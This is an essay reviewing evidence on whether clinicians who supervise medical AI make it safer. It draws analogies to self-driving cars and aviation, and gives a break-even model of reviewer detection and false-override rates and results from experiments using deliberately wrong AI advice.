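Chess is a favourable example for the article's argument. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and everyone learns the result the same day. The argument also depends heavily on the word "consistently". An AI can have the better average and still be worse than doctors at one kind of case, and the article acknowledges that a few recent studies found doctors equal or better, including in cases with atypical features. If someone can identify those cases beforehand, a doctor who handles only them would still improve the results.

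The conclusion is a forecast that AI will be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Whyte objected that some of the studies behind it were simulations and that some contradicted the authors. Emanuel answered that they were predicting four years ahead, and asked whether anyone doubted that AI would be far more advanced than doctors by then. (The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports both remarks in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026.) That is a fair defence of a forecast, but it gives a hospital no reason to remove doctors now. Emanuel made a more practical point to Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), that refusing to accept AI's wider role delays decisions health systems will need to make anyway, such as how to pay for it.

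Wachter replied in an essay, "On Straw Men and Doormen". He agreed that AI will often beat doctors when given a tidy set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But patients don't arrive with tidy facts and often don't know which details matter, so doctors have to find out by asking. The title's doorman is a warning about replacing people, because a hotel that installs an automatic door may discover only afterwards that the doorman also did things that weren't in the job description.

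Emanuel and Baker-Butler answered in September, without the Khoslas, and Wachter (2026) published their text as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*. They dismissed the Oxford study Wachter had relied on, because its participants relayed someone else's symptoms, and pointed to studies in which AI questioned patients directly. They thought the doorman comparison failed because doctors, unlike doormen, can kill people by making mistakes. By one estimate they cite, doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, so whatever else a doctor contributes has to outweigh the harm from the doctor's errors.

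Keeping a physician in the loop has been compared to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features instead of using Waymos. The number given with this comparison is not based on a measured death rate, and the comparison reverses the roles. Emergency braking backs up a human driver, whereas a clinician in the loop backs up the machine, as the driver does in a level 2 car. The medical counterpart of emergency braking is software that warns about dangerous drug combinations while a doctor prescribes as usual. Learning from cars whether a supervisor makes an autonomous system worse would require comparing driverless Waymos with Waymos that carry a supervising driver.

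The two sides were closer by the end of the exchange. Wachter now accepts that AI will eventually learn to extract the important facts from a messy real case. He still thinks Emanuel and Baker-Butler undervalue what doctors do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and underestimate how much patients will keep wanting it, though neither side has measured that value or demand.

*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, by a physician who writes about the quality of care, raises a more basic problem with the evidence. Hospitals have measured for decades whether staff follow recommended steps, and have learned that better scores do not always mean healthier patients. Most of the studies that favour AI score steps of this kind, such as the history taken or the test chosen, often with simulated patients. Ranji points to a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the written diagnoses and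 treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians used the AI in that trial, so its results do not show how AI alone would perform.

Waymo is a useful standard because the case for its cars rests on an outcome, injuries per million miles, rather than on how well they keep to a lane. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters, and say that rules on liability, licensing and payment limit the testing of AI working alone on real patients.

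### Responsibility for developers and hospitals

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) agree that clinicians often miss AI errors but draw a different conclusion. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, they warn against relying on human watchfulness and suggest designing systems that make it more effective. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a 2023 experiment that supports the warning, in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw biased AI predictions.

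*Clinician in the loop* (David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, The BMJ, 2026) shows why a clinician may defer to an AI even after noticing a likely error. In the paper's example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may face a lawsuit if the AI turns out to be right. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues think this makes doctors the final guarantors of systems they did not build and cannot see inside.

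Michelle Mello, a Stanford legal scholar, asked Wachter whether it is fair for a doctor to be sued over an AI's mistake when the AI had been right the last 20 times and the doctor had learned to trust it. Wachter repeated the question to Health Populi.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises proposals that W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, bases on this criticism. Price argues that most clinicians lack the time and expertise to evaluate an AI's recommendations, and that the shortage is worst in poorly funded hospitals. For now, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians a clear, limited role in checking the AI, with training and support. In the longer term, he wants developers to test their systems with minimal help from clinicians, so that regulators can see how the AI performs where medical expertise is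 scarce. After approval, experts would audit random samples.

Evidence from self-driving cars gives this view some support. A driver who corrects a steering error protects only that car, while Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one update. Likewise, a doctor can reject a bad output, but only the developer can retrain the model. Waymo's passengers also have no duty to watch the road, so the company can't rely on them to catch its mistakes.

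Small audits can miss rare errors, however. If an AI makes a dangerous error in one case out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 cases will contain no such error about nine times out of ten. Price's spot checks would find a system that had begun to fail often, but to find rare failures, a hospital would need much larger samples or would have to check the cases where failures are most likely.

### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

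Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research propose changing the division of labour instead. The Radiological Society of North America explains their editorial in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They object that when AI assists on every scan, radiologists don't know when to trust the software and when to trust themselves. Some ignore it and others rely on it too much.

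Rajpurkar and Topol describe three ways to divide the work between AI and radiologists. AI can go first, for example by assembling the patient's history from the record before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can go first, with AI then writing the report and suggesting follow-up. Or the department can divide the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest. A hospital could use different arrangements at different times, such as AI first for chest X-rays overnight and radiologist first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test these arrangements in real clinics.

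Dividing the cases comes closest to what Waymo does, because the machine works unsupervised within limits and hands over the rest. No one has to watch a machine that is nearly always right. The other two arrangements may still require this. For example, a radiologist who reads a history that AI has prepared still has to notice if it left something out.

Topol's views show that supporting driverless cars doesn't commit anyone to doctorless medicine. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that he and the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin organised an open letter supporting autonomous vehicles. But in radiology, he and Rajpurkar think that neither constant AI assistance nor complete automation is best on current evidence.

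### What the two kinds of supervision share

A doctor who approves AI drafts is in much the same position as the driver of a level 2 car. As the machine gets better, both have less reason to look for errors. This problem isn't specific to driving, so it's reasonable to expect clinicians to have trouble staying alert too. How much trouble they have, and how much it harms patients, depends on how the two jobs differ.

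### Time to respond

Drivers need nearly three seconds on average to take over from the car, and sometimes they have less. Clinicians have far more time to respond to most clinical AI. A radiologist can put a doubtful scan aside, open last year's images or ask a colleague. A doctor who approved the wrong tablet in the morning can often phone the patient in the afternoon to correct the mistake. The research on takeover requests therefore applies directly to only a small part of medicine, such as pumps that adjust an anaesthetic or robots that drill into bone.

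Extra time helps only if someone has noticed the problem. When AI wrongly reports a scan as normal, the radiologist gets no more warning than the BlueCruise drivers did. The radiologist may also have only a minute or two to check each scan, even though correcting a missed cancer might still help the patient weeks later.

Stopping is harder in medicine than on the road. A Waymo that can't handle a situation can usually pull over and wait. A patient with sepsis gets worse during the wait, so a medical system that stops needs a clinician who is free to take over. During the San Francisco power cut, cars queuing for help from remote staff blocked traffic, and a similar queue in an emergency department would delay treatment.

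### When errors come to light

After a crash, everyone at the scene knows that something has gone wrong. A missed cancer may be found two years later in another hospital, where nobody knows that AI read the first scan. Some errors are never found. If the AI wrongly flags a thyroid cyst and the patient has a biopsy, the clear result looks like good news rather than evidence of a mistake.

This affects how people learn to trust a system. A driver whose car brakes late can see the gap closing, and the recordings of ordinary driving suggest that many drivers step in for that reason. A clinician who approves 200 normal results may never hear what happened to those patients. Hearing nothing feels like confirmation, so the clinician's trust in the AI can grow whether or not it is reliable.

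The safety of clinical AI is also harder to prove than that of self-driving cars. Waymo can count its crashes within months and compare them with human drivers' crashes. To do the same for AI that reads scans, researchers have to follow patients for years and link records across hospitals, and by then the developer has probably changed the software. Even a clear bad outcome can be hard to trace to one decision. Lazarus points out that care also fails because of poor access, fear, money or bad timing.

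Wachter worries about a single death that makes the news. For most clinical AI, an error that nobody connects with the software seems at least as great a danger. It could affect thousands of patients without any one case being striking enough to prompt an investigation.

### The work of checking

A driver supervising a self-driving car sees the same road as when driving, and can correct the car by turning the wheel. Checking clinical AI, however, can take as long as doing the job. Wachter looks forward to software that summarises a patient's 600-page record. To be sure that the summary left out nothing important, a doctor would have to read all 600 pages. That would take ten hours at a minute a page, so the summary saves time only if the doctor does not check it fully.

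The work of checking an AI's output depends on what the AI finds. A radiologist can go straight to a spot the AI has marked on a lung scan and judge it, but has to search the whole scan to confirm that an unmarked one is clear. False alarms therefore take less work to catch than missed disease, which is often the more dangerous error. A short AI-drafted reply to a patient's message is easier to check, at least if the doctor remembers the patient.

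Correcting the system also takes more work and carries more legal risk in medicine than in driving. A driver can brake without having to justify it, but an endocrinologist who overrules an AI's cancer warning has to write down why and may have to defend the decision in court. This should make clinicians more likely to accept the AI's output, yet Emanuel and his co-authors think doctors override it too often. Both could be true of different tools, since a doctor can ignore a suggested diagnosis more safely than a written warning of cancer.

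### One driver, hundreds of outputs

A level 2 driver supervises one car, while a clinician may approve draft messages, respond to risk alerts and read AI-marked scans in the same afternoon, besides seeing patients. If a doctor approves 300 outputs a day and the AI is wrong in 1% of them, the doctor sees three errors a day among 297 correct outputs that may look just like them. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, an error appears about every three days, and checking each output carefully will seem even less worthwhile.

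Waymo's remote staff are a closer match for this workload than a driver, because they serve many machines. But they respond when a car signals for help, whereas a clinician reviewing every case must find the errors without being alerted. A medical version of the remote staff would get only the cases the AI could not settle, which is how Rajpurkar and Topol's divided caseload would work.

That arrangement changes which patients a clinician sees. Wachter warns that if AI takes the simple cases of high blood pressure and cholesterol, a primary care doctor will be left with only difficult patients, and the mental load could become almost impossible. The doctor's workload would then fall by less than the number of cases, so a hospital that set staffing by case numbers would leave its doctors short of time for the patients who need them most.

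### Drawing an operating domain around patients

Waymo's engineers can draw the operating domain on a map, and the car can detect where it is and whether it is raining. Some medical limits are just as clear, such as the patient's age or the scanner model. Lazarus goes too far in claiming that nothing in medicine resembles landing a plane on a foggy runway. Adjusting a drug dose against a daily blood-pressure reading, in a patient whose diagnosis is settled, is a similarly narrow and repetitive task with a numerical target.

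Other limits are invisible until the system fails. Price cites software that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's physical environment instead of signs of disease. No sensible list of patients and conditions would have excluded the other hospitals, because nobody knew that the hospital itself mattered. Only a test at each new site would have revealed the problem, and The Regulatory Review notes that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise for such tests.

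A patient can also leave the software's approved domain when their health or treatment changes. Someone with simple high blood pressure may become pregnant, or start a drug that damages the kidneys, and the software may not receive that information. When a patient has new symptoms, whether they belong in the domain is unclear from the start. A Waymo can confirm that it is in Phoenix before it sets off, but a system approved only for harmless headaches can't determine whether a patient qualifies until somebody has ruled out the dangerous ones, which is most of the diagnosis.

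## When a human reviewer makes an AI system safer, in theory

The American Medical Association expects doctors who check an AI's work to correct its errors, while Emanuel and his co-authors expect them to introduce new ones. Reviewers normally do both, so review helps if they correct more errors than they introduce. Whether they do depends on how often the AI is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and how often the reviewer changes an answer that was right.

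### The error rate after review

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate and f the false override rate. The detection rate is a share of the AI's wrong outputs, while the false override rate is a share of its correct ones. The errors left after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without a reviewer, the AI system's error rate is e. A reviewer detects a share d of those errors but introduces errors into a share f of the correct outputs. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, meaning that the reviewer corrects more errors than they create. This assumes that the reviewer fixes every error they detect and that all errors do equal harm.

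Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 outputs, there are 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 30 of them but introduces 19 new errors among the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 39 errors. The table compares this with two other cases. All the rates are illustrative, but experiments that show clinicians deliberately wrong AI outputs provide measured rates.

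| Case | e | d | f | Corrected per 1,000 | Introduced per 1,000 | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 5% | 60% | 2% | 30 | 19 | 3.9% |
| Stretched reviewer | 5% | 30% | 2% | 15 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Careful reviewer, better AI | 1% | 60% | 2% | 6 | 20 | 2.4% |

The stretched reviewer makes the results slightly worse than the AI's alone. Regulators tend to picture the careful reviewer, according to *Comment on Chapters 1 and 4* (Price, 2024). Some decision-support software is exempt from FDA regulation because a clinician can, in principle, evaluate its advice. The exemption relies on the clinician having the time, training and inclination to do so.

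False overrides are also easy to forget. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to study paid reviewers but leaves out f. If f is zero, a reviewer may be useless but can't do harm. Anyone who treats a clinician's approval as an extra layer of safety with no downside is making the same assumption.

### How a better AI can make the same reviewer harmful

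In the table, the same careful reviewer is helpful when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and harmful when it is wrong 1% of the time. At the 1% rate, 1,000 outputs include only 10 errors for the reviewer to catch, and the reviewer may wrongly change some of the 990 correct ones. Even a reviewer who caught all 10 errors would introduce about 20 new ones.

The break-even AI error rate is f/(d + f), which is 3.2% for the careful reviewer and 6.3% for the stretched one. Below that rate, the AI does better alone. To improve on an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, the careful reviewer would have to spoil fewer than about one in 165 correct outputs.

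Patients still benefit from the better AI, because the error rate after review falls from 3.9% to 2.4%. A hospital that looked only at its final results would see this improvement and might credit its reviewers. To discover that they were doing harm, it would also have to measure what the AI would have done without them.

In practice, d and f would probably both fall as reviewers learned that the AI is nearly always right and changed fewer of its outputs, whether wrong or correct. The reviewer makes the system safer only if the ratio of d to f exceeds 19 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. The careful reviewer's ratio is 30, which is enough only in the first of these cases. As the AI improves, the reviewer therefore has to get much better at telling its errors from its correct outputs, not just trust it more.

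### Errors that are noticed but not corrected, and errors that do more harm

A reviewer can notice an error and leave it uncorrected, like the endocrinologist who suspects that a cancer warning is wrong but finds it safer to follow. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test outside medicine in which experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings at similar rates whether the AI was wrong (21%) or right (17%). If they had acted on every disagreement, their review would have helped only if the AI was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

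The assumption of equal harm matters more in medicine. If each AI error does more harm than each false override, a reviewer can be worth having even when the total number of errors goes up. With the better AI, the careful reviewer introduces 3.3 errors for each one they correct, so they do more good than harm if an AI error is, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as a false override. A missed cancer is easily more than 3.3 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall.

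However, some false overrides cause missed cancers. Suppose 30 women in 10,000 have breast cancer, and the AI flags 27 of them. A radiologist who catches 60% of the AI's misses finds about two of the other three. But if the radiologist also dismisses 10% of the AI's correct flags, about three more cancers are missed, and the total rises from three to about four. To reduce the total, the radiologist would have to dismiss fewer than 7% of the correct flags. A department could prevent any increase in missed cancers by letting radiologists add recalls but not cancel the AI's, although more healthy women would come back for tests.

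### The time that checking takes

Suppose a clinic's AI drafts 240 replies to patients. Without AI, staff would need 12 hours to write them, at three minutes each. Checking the drafts takes two hours at 30 seconds each, or eight hours at two minutes each, so the quick check saves ten hours and the careful check saves four. If the clinic cuts its staffing by ten hours, staff won't have time for the careful check, even if clinic policy requires it.

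*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that it is incoherent to expect both benefits from general-purpose AI, because when software does a person's analysis, checking it properly means doing the analysis again. This is true of Wachter's 600-page record, but the claim is too strong for a short reply to a patient.

Naito (2026) proposes in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of outputs multiplied by the time needed to review each one must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Otherwise, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. Naito presents this as an untested hypothesis but cites some evidence from patent offices. When promotion left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito thinks hospitals may avoid the problem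 because they control their caseload. That may be optimistic, since a single visit can now produce a note, a summary, and several alerts and draft messages.

The time a reviewer spends also affects the detection rate. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the theory of searching for lost objects. If a reviewer needs m minutes on average to find an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/m), where exp is the exponential function. If the average is two minutes, the reviewer finds 22% of errors in 30 seconds, 63% in two minutes and 86% in four. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

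The next table applies those detection rates to the 240 drafts, assuming that 5% of the drafts are wrong and the false override rate is 2%. The last row also assumes that nine of the 12 errors are in the 60 drafts with the lowest AI confidence.

| What the reviewer checks | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Every draft for 30 seconds | 2 | 14 |
| Every draft for 2 minutes | 8 | 9 |
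| 60 random drafts for 2 minutes | 2 | 11 |
| The 60 least certain drafts for 2 minutes | 2 | 7 |

Skimming every draft is the worst choice here, though it would look better if a hurried reviewer also changed fewer correct drafts. Spending two hours on the uncertain drafts works better than spending eight hours on all of them, because fewer than 2% of the other drafts are wrong, which is below the reviewer's break-even point. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) proposes a policy of this kind, which is much like Leibig and colleagues' scheme for mammograms and also needs reliable confidence scores. Reviewing only the uncertain drafts also means that nobody checks 180 of the 240 replies before they go out, so the clinic would have given up case-by-case review.

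Another option is to make errors quicker to find, for example by linking each sentence of a draft to its source in the record. If that halved the average search time to one minute, a 30-second check would catch 39% of errors instead of 22%. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

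Lijo also works out when checking stops being worth the time. If checking a draft takes five minutes and fixing an error takes ten, but an error that slips through wastes 600 minutes, checking saves time only while the AI is wrong in more than 0.85% of drafts. To be 95% confident that the AI is below that rate, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. Medical errors can do far more harm than wasting ten hours of work, which would lower the threshold. At 0.01%, the audit would need about 30,000 drafts without an error.

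Reviewers who overestimate the AI's accuracy look more productive than they are. In Lijo's model, if they believe it makes a tenth of its actual errors, they can save about 12 minutes on each task, but the net loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with the errors they missed. Lijo tested the idea with an AI model as the reviewer, so the result is weak evidence about people. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each document than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of documents, compared with none when it had the true rate.

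### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a laboratory version of baggage screening in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed something similar in specialists in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the exams the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 exams in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the clinic and the study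 session differed in other ways too. But one would expect radiologists to try harder when they believed the patients were real.

The false alarm rate was also lower in the clinic, at 20% against 27%, although that difference could be due to chance. When targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one and stop searching sooner, so d and f tend to fall together. The effect persists even when people have unlimited time, so letting clinicians set their own pace won't remove it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that drivers also overlook hazards more often when hazards are rare.

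A radiologist who checks exams that an AI has labeled normal faces an even harder search. In the earlier example, nearly 10,000 such exams contained only three cancers.

Rare errors also give people less reason to look. Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers' pay depends only on the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to sustain their effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Under the simplest payment scheme, the minimum pay is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it is five times higher at an error rate of 1% than at 5%. They propose planting known errors and rewarding reviewers for catching them. Cachon and Hamsa Bastani call a similar result the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that an organisation may sensibly choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people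 engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same conflict between the AI's quality and its user's effort.

Hospitals don't pay doctors for each error they catch, and doctors have a professional duty that these models leave out. But reviewing a correct draft still takes time away from patients.

### Long monitoring and competing tasks

The classic account of supervising machines is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants. Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need alarms to detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

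Bainbridge's deeper objection was to the job of monitoring itself. Companies automate a decision because the machine makes it better than the operator does, then ask the operator to check that the machine is right. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see how it can be good enough to approve the machine's. Bainbridge concluded, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." The objection is strongest when the clinician has only the same data as the AI. A doctor who has examined the patient can check a recommendation against information the AI didn't have.

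Later work on pilots supports the pessimism about monitoring. *Vigilance impossible* (2015), by NASA's Stephen Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler, studied people who monitored automated flight functions. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Mission Impossible?*, the two concluded that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, however carefully an employer selects and trains them.

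This research fits some medical jobs better than others. An anaesthetist watching a self-adjusting pump is in much the same position as a plant operator. A doctor working through draft replies has to open and sign each one, so the half-hour limit may not apply in the same way, but rare errors are still hard to catch.

Clinicians also have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that people become complacent about a machine when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts became complacent as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome the problem. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. A second reviewer or a reminder to be careful may therefore help less than a hospital hopes.

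A heavy workload doesn't always make operators trust the computer, however. Bainbridge cites a 1972 paper in which operators left decisions to the computer when work was light but overrode it much more often when they were busy. A heavy workload could therefore raise the false override rate as well as lower the detection rate.

### Fluent output and shared blind spots

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Language models often fail without obvious signs, because a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that the models' confident tone makes errors hard to detect and that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) suggests this is because a coherent recommendation reduces the effort people put into thinking of an alternative,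 which makes them more likely to accept it uncritically.

A reviewer may also struggle with the same cases as the AI. Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of cancers and the AI misses ten. If their errors were unrelated, the radiologist would find about eight of the ten. If both have trouble with the same faint tumours, the radiologist might find only three. A clinician's general accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to the detection rate, which depends only on the cases the AI gets wrong.

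Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a related mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. A doctor and an AI partly rely on the same evidence, but the doctor treats the AI's advice as independent. For example, a doctor who has already read a blood test may take the AI's agreement as further support, even though it only reflects the same test.

When the doctor and the AI share little evidence, the AI's advice helps despite this mistake. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the doctor's decisions worse. With high overlap, the doctor with AI advice is never the best choice, and as the AI improves, the best choice switches directly from the doctor alone to the AI alone. In all three situations, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and doctors don't learn to use it better. The model assumes that doctors don't learn, but training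 that taught them what the AI had already taken into account could change the result.

### What pilots do differently

Several medical writers drew lessons from aviation in 2026. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians and airline safety staff, describes the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The pilots relied on the automatic throttle to control their speed, not realising they had set it up wrongly, and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air. *The digital scalpel* similarly warns surgeons about complacency under autopilot.

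Aviation is also the best reason to be hopeful about human supervision. Ong and colleagues note that the death rate among airline passengers has halved every decade, during a period when pilots relied heavily on automation. This shows that people and automation can work together very safely when a whole industry organises itself around that goal. It doesn't show that pilots are good monitors, because many other things also made flying safer.

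Pilots have several kinds of support that clinicians usually lack. Automatic landing systems have certified limits, such as a maximum crosswind, and pilots must not use them outside those limits. Standard alerts can warn the crew when a system reaches its limits. Ong and colleagues say it is still unclear whether engineers can build generative AI with comparable limits and warnings. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in a simulator every three years. The US Federal Aviation Administration tells pilots to keep up their manual flying and to keep checking that the automation's outputs are reasonable. Vaishya and Vaish want surgeons in training to practice and be tested regularly without AI. Bainbridge had already observed that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

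Pilots also record their altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan. This practice is better than the logs Bainbridge criticised because the plan gives pilots an expected value that doesn't come from the instrument they are checking. Cognitive forcing could give clinicians a similar check, since a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's. But reaching that diagnosis takes about as long as it would without the AI, so a hospital that adopts this safeguard loses much of the time it hoped to save.

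## Experiments in which the AI is deliberately wrong

To measure how often clinicians detect an AI's errors, researchers have to know which of its outputs are wrong. The simplest way is to write some wrong outputs themselves, show them to clinicians and count how many the clinicians correct. Other experiments use a real AI's mistakes, on cases where it makes many. Either way, a clinician may see more AI errors in an hour than in weeks of ordinary work.

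### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated an AI that breaks down while doctors are using it. Their 48 participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but had edited its advice to get steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants a further sign that something was broken.

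The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents, who practise under supervision. Only 11 were experienced doctors. The results were much the same after the researchers adjusted for experience, though 11 is too few to show that senior doctors would do no better.

With the AI's advice, participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because half of the sounds in each block were abnormal. Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and these first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. Their final answers became less accurate because they changed correct first answers to match the AI.

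After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. All 48 had just seen ten wrong answers in a row, yet their average trust in the system had fallen only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Two definitions of successful oversight

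Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight. The first requires the doctor and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the doctor alone. Oversight in the experiment met only one of these definitions.

| Block | AI's accuracy | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the doctor alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No | Yes |
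| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | No |

No block met both definitions. In the first block, the AI was wrong 10% of the time, but participants using it were wrong nearly 19% of the time. They must therefore have given wrong answers to at least 10% of the sounds the AI had classified correctly, and to about 21% if they also caught all of its errors. The break-even condition predicts this harm from false overrides when an AI is fairly accurate. In the later blocks, participants corrected some of the AI's mistakes but would have done better without it.

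The two definitions suit different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI needs to know whether its doctors do better with it than without it. If the hospital already relies on the AI and is deciding whether doctors should keep checking it, the comparison with the AI alone matters more. That comparison is a very easy test in the last block, because the AI is always wrong there and anyone who disagrees with it even once will beat it.

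The figures for doctors alone come only from the 24 participants who answered before seeing the advice. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the decline, though it would probably have made those 24 participants' first answers less accurate too.

### Wrong suggestions on scans

An earlier experiment found a much larger effect in radiologists. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the number of radiologists at each level of experience.

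| Radiologists | Number | Correct grade when the AI was right | Correct grade when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82% | 46% |

When the AI was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a department that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not have seen how much experience mattered. The least experienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own grading skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Radiologists who rate the AI so far above themselves have little reason to overrule it.

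A radiologist could reject the AI's grade and then choose another wrong one, so these figures are not quite detection rates. The experiment also had no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have graded correctly by themselves.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment, led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. The experiment used the AI's real output, which missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers' median sensitivity for those cancers (the share they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

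The AI's only error on these cancers was leaving them unmarked, and readers then missed many that they had been able to find without it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on these cases with the AI (0.44 a second instead of 0.47), and the fixations were slightly shorter. Those changes look too small to explain the whole drop in detection. Readers may also have looked at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

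In 14 cancer-free cases where the AI raised a false alarm, by contrast, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark carried a suspicion score, and a low score on an odd-looking area may have reassured them. The comparison supports the earlier point that missed disease is harder to catch than a false alarm.

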